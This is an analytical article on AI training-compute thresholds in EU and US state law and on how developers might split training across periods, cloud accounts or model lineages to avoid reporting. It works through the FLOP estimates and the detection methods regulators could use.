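# Evading compute thresholds by splitting training across periods, chips and model lineages

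## What compute thresholds count and what compute records show

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a law places extra duties on the model's developer. The European Union, California and New York have each written one into law. Developers of models above the threshold must, for example, test the model for dangerous capabilities, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while developers of models below it have fewer duties or none. The threshold applies to a model, so whoever enforces it needs to know the total computation used to train that model. This total is hard to establish because training can stop and resume months later, move between data centres, or pass from one company to another, while most available records cover machines, jobs, customers or calendar periods. A model built in pieces can therefore exceed the threshold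 even though each record shows an amount below it.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. Calculating that distance requires both the car's speed and the time it spent driving.

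### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, but nobody can test that before the model exists. Training compute serves as a stand-in because it is linked to how well a language model learns. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts text better. Researchers have found that the prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more compute to train larger models on more data. These regularities are called scaling laws. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, call compute the best available proxy for capability before a model's release. A developer can also calculate the figure before training starts, and an outsider can check at least part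 of it without seeing the model's secrets. Only very expensive projects reach the thresholds, which spares universities and small firms.

Training compute is only a loose proxy for what a model can do, though. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whose smaller versions could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, by an amount the article puts at the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months. A little extra training at the end can also make a large difference. Erben and colleagues mention a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used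 about 2% of the original compute. The article therefore treats a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look. The filter still needs a complete count, because a total that omits half of a model's training is a very poor guide to what the model can do.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model. During training the model reads text in small units called tokens, roughly pieces of words. For each token there is a forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. Then comes a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters and costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

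C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so for them N is the number of active parameters. The formula leaves out compute that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but this matters little unless most of the training texts are very long.

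The other method starts from the machines:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it reaches in practice. For language models it usually lies between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish.

For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's estimate is about 6% too low. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the run lasted 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the second formula gives 3.9 ×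 10^25 FLOP.

That close agreement is partly due to the choice of 70 days and 40% utilisation, which are round numbers for illustration, not Meta's own. Erben and colleagues say a large run usually lasts two to four months. The same chips would deliver 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days at 20% utilisation and 1.0 × 10^26 in 120 days at 60%. Someone who knew only how many chips Meta used would have to allow for that sixfold range, and so could not tell whether the run reached the American threshold of 10^26.

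The two methods agree much more closely when more information is available. Across 23 estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators take the geometric mean, which is about 18% from either figure when they differ by 1.4 times. The European Commission's (2025) guidance on the AI Act is less strict. It lets developers choose their method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could thus have a model at 1.04 × 10^25, just over the EU's main threshold. Errors of this size matter only near a threshold, but leaving out a whole stage of training can distort the count far more.

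### The thresholds at the end of 2026

| Rule | Amount | What follows for a model above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | The Commission generally treats it as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | Guidance, not binding law |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The Act presumes "high impact capabilities", which brings duties on systemic risk | In force |
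| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | It counts as a frontier model | In force |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | It counts as a frontier model | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission based it on eight models, most with between one and four billion parameters, whose training totals ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says that a model above 10^23 may not count as general-purpose if it lacks generality, and that a model below 10^23 may still count. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that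 its model will pass it, and can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment to it on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the compute threshold among the amendment's changes. The threshold matches California's, and both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. The United States currently has no federal compute threshold. The first one to take effect anywhere was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President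 Trump revoked on returning to office.

The EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^23 criterion in its guidelines both appear unchanged as of early December, although several people close to the Act have wanted the figures to change. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the main threshold to 10^26 FLOP, since the current one would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In a statement listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, those who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that a figure suited to a handful of models might soon stop working. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that EU governments had also urged an update and that the Commission had not committed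 to one. The legislature amended the AI Act that summer but kept 10^25 in Article 51(2), as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of 30 July, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission can change the figure by itself, through a delegated act under Article 51(3), but it does not appear to have done so.

These rules differ in which compute they count as well as in their thresholds. For the 10^25 test, the Commission counts cumulative compute, meaning all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of private synthetic data. For the 10^23 test, it counts only the operations that directly contributed to updating the parameters. One model can therefore have two different, correct totals under the same Act. Both totals exclude some compute,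 such as that used for safety evaluations, for experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge, and for training a parent model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation. California and New York count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### What the records hold

Records fit these rules badly because the thresholds apply to models, while nearly every record that someone other than the developer might hold is about machines. One formula calculates compute from the model's number of parameters and tokens, and the other uses the number of chips, their speed, their hours and their utilisation.

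The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of the training process and the computing resources used, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. An honest developer with good files can add up its own total compute, however many stages the training had. It is hard for anyone else to check that total, or to find a model that its developer never declared.

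The most detailed evidence comes from logs of how busy each chip was and when. These logs cover every kind of training, including kinds not yet invented, which is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation. But the logs do not separate one use of a chip from another. When two programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure the utilisation of each, and even when a chip runs only one program, the log does not distinguish training that counts towards a threshold from an evaluation that does not. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster. This is sensible, but averages are even harder to attribute to a particular model.

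Job records come closer to what the law needs. A job is a program submitted to run on a set of chips, and in the simplest case one job trains one model from start to finish. Cloud companies hold metadata on these jobs that they could use to estimate the size of a training run, though Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives regulators clear authority to demand that metadata. But training one model can also take several jobs. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from which training can continue. Training that resumes from a checkpoint can appear as a new job, and its record need not refer to the earlier one.

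Customer records, such as bills and identity checks, tie computing to a person or company. Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify customers with access to large amounts of compute, as under rules against money laundering. A bill usually lists chip-hours, and converting these to FLOP takes some guesswork. The European Commission estimates that one unnamed language model, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. If the developer had used a number format with half as many bits, the chips' peak speed would have been about twice as high, and so would the FLOP estimate for the same hours and utilisation. More seriously, the customer may have used those hours for several models, or to run a finished model for its users, which is not training.

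A register of large clusters and their owners, also proposed in the Joint Research Centre study, would record computing capacity but not how it is used. At 40% utilisation, the 16,384 chips from the Llama example perform 10^25 operations in about 18 days. An owner could perform that many operations every month without training any single model above the threshold, so a register would mainly help a regulator decide which clusters to investigate.

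Other reports give the total for a fixed reporting period. Totals from different periods are easy to add together. When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's guidance similarly tells developers to apply the hardware formula to each stretch of time and sum the results. But such a sum is meaningful only if someone knows which stretches belong to the same model.

Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in four equal stages, each as a separate job. Each job uses about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold, but the total for the finished model is nearly four times that threshold. All four job records can be accurate and still omit the fact that each stage after the first began with the weights from the previous one.

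Better machine security does not automatically provide a running total of the operations a machine performs. Launch attestation, for example, lets a remote inspector confirm that a machine started with approved software, but does not record how much work the machine did afterward. As the machine starts, a protected component takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs it with a key that outsiders can verify. The signed statement is the same whether the machine then runs for a minute or three months, and it normally does not cover the weights or data that the software later reads. To produce a running total, the approved software would itself have to count operations, preserve the count through every restart, sign the readings and link them to a particular set of weights. Launch attestation can help an inspector trust such a counter.

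### Compute structuring

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and some customers make several smaller deposits to avoid the report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. By analogy, compute structuring means dividing a model's training so that each part stays below a compute threshold.

The analogy is useful but imperfect. Splitting a large deposit can mean that no report is due, but splitting a training run does not by itself lift the duties on the model, at least under the EU's rule, which counts cumulative compute. The model trained in four stages is over the threshold whether or not anyone notices. Splitting therefore mainly reduces the chance of detection, except where the rules on what counts leave part of the work out of the total. Innocent explanations are also much more common for split training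 runs than for split deposits. Developers stop and restart training because hardware fails, a better data set arrives or another team needs the chips, so a series of medium-sized jobs is not evidence of bad intent.

Adding up deposits is also easier for banks than adding up computing would be for a regulator. Banks must treat a customer's cash deposits within one business day as a single transaction if they know that the same person is behind them, so they can total deposits by person and day. A regulator would have to total computing by model, over a development period that can run for months or years, and most of the records do not show which model the computing was for.

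## Training divided across reporting periods

A report that covers a fixed period can understate a model's training compute, even if it names the model. Suppose every developer had to report the training compute of each of its models once a quarter, and one developer spent 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model at an even pace over twelve months. Each of the four reports would show 3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, although the finished model exceeds that threshold by a fifth. Annual reports would show the full total only if training began in January. If it began in July, two annual reports would show 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, also below the threshold.

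Checkpoints make it easy to stop training in one period and continue in another, especially if they also hold the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that sets how far to adjust each parameter. Training can then continue almost as if it had never stopped, on the same chips or on different ones. The compute count restarts from zero in the next period's report, even though the model keeps everything it has already learned. Calendar-year reporting would split even an ordinary four-month run from November to February in half.

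### Fixed windows, rolling windows and lifetime totals

A regulator could respond by lengthening the reporting period, totaling the latest twelve months of training compute every month (a rolling window), or requiring each checkpoint to carry a running total of all the compute used to produce it. The table applies these methods to five training schedules, each using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at an even pace. Amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so a figure above 10 means the method catches the model.

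| Months of training | Largest quarter | Largest calendar year | Largest rolling 12 months | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to December | 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| July to June | 3 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| November to February | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| July to December, then April to September | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| July to December of the following year | 2 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Fixed windows require the least record-keeping, since each model needs only one figure per period. Their weakness is that a developer can stay under the threshold by splitting a run across two periods. But a run no longer than the window touches at most two periods, so at least half of its compute must fall in one of them. A regulator with annual figures could therefore look more closely at any model that passes half the threshold in a year. That would catch every run of up to twelve months that exceeds the threshold,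 but it would also mean examining some models whose true total is well below it.

A rolling twelve-month window removes the boundary between reporting periods, so it catches any run completed within twelve months, whatever month it starts. But the developer has to keep monthly figures for each model and recalculate the total every month. Longer runs can still stay under the threshold. If training proceeds at an even pace, the largest total in any window is the run's total multiplied by the window's length and divided by the run's length. The largest total in the example therefore falls to the threshold when the run lasts 14.4 months. Pausing training also lowers the largest total. In the fourth schedule, three idle months in the middle reduce it to 9 × 10^25. A 24-month window would catch both of the longer schedules, but a long enough run could still avoid it.

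A lifetime total does not reset when a reporting period ends. When training resumes, the count continues from the number stored with the checkpoint, and the next checkpoint stores the new sum. Storing the number is much easier than keeping it trustworthy through years of copying, file conversion and staff turnover, because anyone who can strip it from a checkpoint can restart the count from zero. Period totals are a useful check. The operations that a developer adds to all its lifetime totals in one quarter should roughly match the training work its chips did in that quarter. If the lifetime totals grew by much less, that would suggest that some model is missing from them.

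A running total alone is also not enough once training branches. Suppose a developer takes a checkpoint trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, trains two copies of it with another 10^25 FLOP each, and then merges them. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but this counts the shared training twice. The correct figure is 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base once and adding only the compute unique to each branch. To do so, a developer needs to record each checkpoint's parent as well as its running total.

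EU law already counts a model's training compute over its lifetime, in principle. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. A new large pre-training run, however, creates a new model, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm's commentary. A test based on one-third of the training compute now applies only to outsiders who modify a model, though earlier working documents would also have applied it to the original developer.

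A developer cannot use that exception to restart the count by calling the second half of its training a new run. Under the Commission's annex on compute, when a developer builds existing weights into a model, for instance by using them as the starting point, the total must include the compute that produced those weights.

Continuing to train an old model can also give a developer more time to comply. Clifford Chance sees an argument that models on the EU market before August 2025 keep their later compliance date of August 2027 even if their developer trains them further. On that reading, more training could push a model over the threshold some time before the duties take effect.

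The EU rule covers every schedule in the table, but usually only the developer knows the lifetime compute total. A cloud company would have to reconstruct it from separate jobs, perhaps with an algorithm that links each job to the one before it.

### How far a developer can stretch a run

A twelve-month rolling window would be good enough if nobody had reason to train for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that a developer who starts a long run too early will be overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money.

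Suppose the developer must finish by a fixed deadline D and starts T years before it. Let g be the combined rate at which hardware, software and investment improve what the developer can do per year of training. The useful training completed by the deadline is then

E(T) = E0 × e^(g(D − T)) × T

where E0 is the amount achievable per year at time zero. Increasing T gives the run more time, which raises the last factor, but it also means starting with worse resources, which lowers the exponential one. The derivative with respect to T is E0 × e^(g(D − T)) × (1 − gT). It equals zero when gT = 1, so the best length is

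T = 1/g = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

Here gH is the growth rate of computing per dollar, gS that of algorithmic efficiency and gI that of spending. Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Recent factors of about 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for investment give rates of 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. They sum to 2.67, and 1/2.67 of a year is about 4.5 months. The hardware and investment factors multiply to 4.8, which matches the yearly growth in frontier training compute reported in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The same calculation with the slower rates available in 2022 gave 6.5 months.

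The derivation assumes that the developer commits to one set of machines at the start, but a developer can save a checkpoint and resume on newer ones. A May 2026 revision of *The longest training run* allowed for this, with rising budgets paying for new chips during the run, and the limit rose from 6.5 to 10.2 months. With newer growth rates, the revised formula gives about 6.3 months instead of 4.5. Similarly, Epoch AI now leaves investment out of its main estimate because developers can add newly bought chips partway through. With hardware improving 1.35 times a year and algorithms 3 times, that estimate is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2.

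Slower progress lengthens the limit because developers gain less by waiting. If all three growth rates halved, the limit would double from 4.5 months to nine. If only spending stopped growing, it would be about 8.5 months. But the rates may not be independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute, so a fall in spending growth would slow software progress too. If only hardware kept improving, the limit would exceed three years. A rolling window that is long enough while progress is fast could therefore be too short when progress slows.

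A training run can exceed the formula's best length, but it will achieve less by the deadline, and the size of the loss depends heavily on which growth rates apply. Using Epoch's rates for hardware and software alone, a twelve-month run achieves about 94% as much by the deadline as an 8.6-month run, and a fifteen-month run about 83%. With investment included, the same two runs achieve about a half and a third of the best result. A developer that can add chips during the run might well accept the smaller loss to stay under a limit on its twelve-month total. A developer that only needs to clear 10^25 FLOP, and is not racing to build the largest model of the year, has even more room to extend its run.

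The theory also fits poorly with what developers have done. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* (2023), written in a mentorship programme with Epoch's researchers, found 95 training runs, out of 746, with enough data to test it. The longest had lasted six months, which ruled out the tightest version of the limit, then 5.4 months, but not the looser ones. The chips were on average two and a half years old, which roughly doubled the cost of the computing. Developers who timed their runs to catch the best hardware would not have chosen such old chips. New chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few months often gains nothing. The owner can also use the chips for something else afterwards, whereas the formula assigns their whole price to one run.

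The post also found that longer runs got more computing per dollar, even among the largest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the post charged each run the full price of its chips, which almost guarantees the result. The replies from people associated with EleutherAI, a group of open-source AI researchers, are more telling. They said that developers find hardware and software progress too hard to predict to plan around. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware midway through training GPT-4, which made the run longer. The post still estimates a rough maximum of six months for runs before 2030, based on the data alone.

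More recent figures suggest that this maximum will not hold. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that runs have rarely lasted more than six months, but Epoch AI also finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, it would reach nine months around 2027. Epoch AI estimates that it would reach a full year around 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2036. A twelve-month window is therefore probably long enough for most ordinary runs today. The theory gives little assurance that a developer with a reason to prolong a run would not do so, because developers do not seem to choose run lengths the way it assumes.

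### Continuous training

Erben and colleagues describe a possible shift towards continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating a model instead of training it in distinct runs. Compute would then build up gradually, with no clear start or end date to record. The limit on run length is also weaker for continuous training, because it depends on a developer more or less fixing its training method at the start. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* pointed out that developers can resume saved runs with improved methods. A developer that can upgrade both chips and methods along the way loses much less by starting early.

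A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that receives another 2 × 10^23 every month reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 after twenty months. The updates add 6 × 10^23 FLOP per quarter and 2.4 × 10^24 per year, so a rolling quarterly or annual total that covers only the updates would stay well below the threshold. A lifetime total shows when the model crosses the threshold, provided that the developer keeps adding to it after release. The Commission asks developers whose first estimate is below the threshold to monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including its time on the market.

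A lifetime total has a drawback for models of this kind because it never falls. After several years of updates, it may include a lot of computation on outdated data, some of which no longer adds much to the model's capabilities. The model would eventually cross the threshold even if each update did little more than keep its knowledge current. Restarting the count every few years would avoid this, but it would also bring back a boundary across which developers could split training. It seems better to keep the full count and let developers argue that a particular model poses no systemic risk, as the AI Act already allows.

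Erben and colleagues propose instead that a developer notify the regulator when it commits to a programme of training that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined time. They do not say how long that time should be, though it affects whether and when the developer would have to notify. In the example, a twelve-month forecast made at the outset gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A developer that made only this forecast would miss the crossing, but one that repeated it every month would foresee the crossing after about eight months, a year before it happens.

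### When a developer knows that a model will cross

The EU's two-week notification deadline does not depend on any reporting period, and quarterly reports could arrive months after that deadline. It is harder to decide when a developer counts as knowing that its model will cross the threshold, because an early notice relies on guesswork and a late one leaves the regulator little time to prepare.

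The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. The Act's rationale is that training on this scale takes planning and requires developers to set aside computing resources in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks for filing a notice start then. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. Developers file it through EU SEND, a secure online platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

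Erben and colleagues looked for the point at which a developer's knowledge becomes firm enough. They list six:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | The most it could use, with very high uncertainty |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | A rough size for the model and its data |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A better estimate, based on tests |
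| Committing the resources | Days to 2 weeks before | A high-confidence estimate |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | The final figure |

Erben and colleagues favour the point at which the developer commits the resources, because the estimate is then reliable and most of the money is still unspent. The study is inconsistent about how early this comes. The table gives a range of days to two weeks before training. According to the summary, developers typically know one to three weeks before training, but a different passage in the summary has them settling their compute allocation three to four weeks before. The difference matters because a developer that knows four weeks ahead must notify before training starts, while one that knows only a few days ahead can lawfully notify after it has begun. Erben and colleagues would also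 require a fuller report at the end of training and another when the model is final.

Under a test based on commitment, a developer that commits to one stage at a time can delay its notice but not avoid it. Take the model from the earlier example, trained in four stages of about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. A developer that has firmly decided only on the first stage has nothing to report, because the expected total is below the threshold. When it commits to the second, the expected total rises to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the two-week notification period begins. If it had planned all four stages from the outset, it should have notified before the first. These cases differ in the developer's internal plans, which compute records do not contain. Erben and colleagues suggest that the notice include the shortest and longest planned duration and a timeline with milestones, which would at least record the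 developer's stated plan.

The EU can now ask for such evidence. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know of a plan that isn't in any filing. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can on its own initiative classify the model as posing systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

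Knowledge that a model will exceed the threshold is hardest to establish when one developer continues another's training. Erben and colleagues propose that notification be due once it is reasonably certain that the original and new compute together will exceed the threshold. If the first developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the second commits to another 3 × 10^24, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25, although neither developer reaches the threshold alone. Whichever of them is legally responsible, the second developer can only know the total if it knows how much compute the first one used. A lifetime compute total stored with the checkpoint would provide this information. Otherwise, the second developer has to estimate the earlier compute from the model's size and training data, and it may not know how much data the first developer used.

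## Training divided among cloud accounts and providers

A developer that rents its computing can spread one model's training over several accounts or cloud companies, so that each company has only part of the record. If a model needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and its developer does a third of the training with each of three providers, each provider records 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the 10^26 threshold, and only the developer has the total.

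The developer can run the pieces in sequence or side by side. In a sequence, one job trains the model and saves a checkpoint, and a job under another account continues from there. Side by side, each account trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the copies exchange updates so that they remain one model. This is called data parallelism, and chips within a single data centre usually divide the work the same way. Parallel copies normally exchange data after every training step, so a provider has much more traffic to notice than in a sequence, where the accounts only occasionally hand over a checkpoint.

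### What a provider can see

The idea of using cloud companies as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The law already requires banks and airlines to check identities, keep records and turn some customers away. Heim and colleagues would give similar duties to compute providers, their term for firms that supply large-scale computing to others or to their own AI teams. A company that trains on its own machines would therefore have to keep records as if it were its own customer.

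Providers already collect most of the information they would need, because they have to send bills, maintain machines and detect fraud:

| Kind of information | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes |
| Billing | Hardware booked, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes |
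| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do |
| Content of the job | Code, data, training settings | No |

A provider can estimate a customer's compute from billing and usage records without opening the customer's files. If a customer books 4,000 H100 chips for 60 days, the bill alone gives an upper limit of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed. If usage records show that the chips ran at 40% utilisation, the estimate falls to 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Heim and colleagues consider billing data very hard for a customer to alter, since the provider controls the hardware. Identity data is less reliable because customers can supply false details.

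A job's purpose is harder to determine. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably recognise large-scale training of a new model and large-scale inference, which means running a finished model for its users. But a provider cannot currently check which model a job trained, or which checkpoint it started from, without looking at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing might eventually help by using protected hardware to let customers prove particular facts about a job while keeping the rest secret.

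Even without that, a single provider can connect two of its own jobs. It knows that the same customer paid for both, that one began soon after the other ended, and that they used similar hardware. If the jobs run at the same time and exchange data, the provider can observe both ends of the connection. When the jobs run with different companies, each company sees data moving to or from an outside address but knows little about what happens there, so neither has grounds to add the other's compute to its own estimate.

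Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form so that someone can combine the reports. Cloud companies already exchange customer information with other firms to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk. To protect privacy, reports could use an identifier instead of a customer's legal name, but the totals will be right only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer. Corporate groups with many subsidiaries make this harder. For these, Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include tracing who ultimately owns a company.

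### Identity checks and reporting duties in 2026

Early American plans for "know your customer" rules, the banking term for such identity checks, covered only some customers. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule on identity checks in early 2024, before the order was revoked. Heim and colleagues had wanted to extend the scheme to domestic customers. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required data centres to check any customer who used enough computing to train a model that the bill covered.

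Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, objected that such rules reveal how to avoid them. If the check applies above a fixed amount of computing in one facility, a customer can stay below that amount in each of several facilities. This is a good argument against checking only the customers who could train a whole frontier model in one place. It is less persuasive against identity checks that start at much smaller purchases, particularly if someone adds up the purchases afterwards.

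The United States introduced a more demanding rule on 19 November 2026, for export control reasons. Until then, a company that could not lawfully buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The bureau concluded that its regulations did not cover the sale of cloud computing capacity, and it repeated this view in 2014.

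Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so for these purposes it works as a know-your-customer rule.

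"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The law firm Perkins Coie equated 790,000,000 TPP, a quota under an earlier rule, with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. At that rate, the new limit is about 760 chips. That many H100s running at peak speed would take a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, but only five months to perform 10^25.

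The rule has large gaps as a check on split training. It does not apply to customers from most of the world, and it concerns the capacity a customer can use, regardless of purpose, apart from an exemption for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. The rule adds up capacity within one data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Because that definition depends on network links between sites, it would not obviously combine the capacity that one customer rents from two unrelated companies.

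Some firms are going further than the rule requires. Bitdeer AI Cloud has strengthened its identity reviews for all customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026). *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia asks smaller cloud companies for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. If so, Nvidia may be better able than any single cloud company to notice when the same customer uses several of them, although a list of planned capacity does not show what the customer trained.

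### From job records to a suspicion

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) turns the proposal of Heim and colleagues into two algorithms. One sorts jobs by whether they could be training, and the other adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. Together they produce a list of customers for a regulator to inspect, and the regulator would then have to determine whether any of them had broken a rule.

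The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model, and that these companies can record the measurements described above without violating privacy, can verify who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. It also assumes that developers want to finish a model within a reasonable time, which Seferis and Fist put at about 18 months at most, with 100 days as typical. The method is not meant to stop a developer that is willing to take three years or more, since by then the state of the art will have advanced and others will have had time to react.

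The assumptions about measurements and identity are fairly safe, given what providers already collect. The assumption about reporting across companies is the weakest. Seferis and Fist say that such reporting exists only in part and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would need to agree on an international body and a standard procedure. They suggest that providers might begin to exchange records voluntarily.

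The assumption that there are few providers is also doubtful, because many companies that could not host a whole frontier run could host part of one. Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers does not matter, which is roughly true if every provider reports to a central register. If providers instead compared records in pairs, ten providers would need 45 arrangements and a hundred would need 4,950.

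The assumption about time is weaker for a developer that only wants to exceed 10^25 FLOP, which loses less by training slowly.

#### Sorting the jobs

The sorting algorithm classifies a job as "training" if the customer declares it as training. For every other job, it compares three quantities with fixed limits: the total number of operations the hardware could have performed, the number per second, and the speed of the connection between machines. A job that reaches all three limits counts as "training", one that reaches only one or two as "potentially training", and one that reaches none as "non-training".

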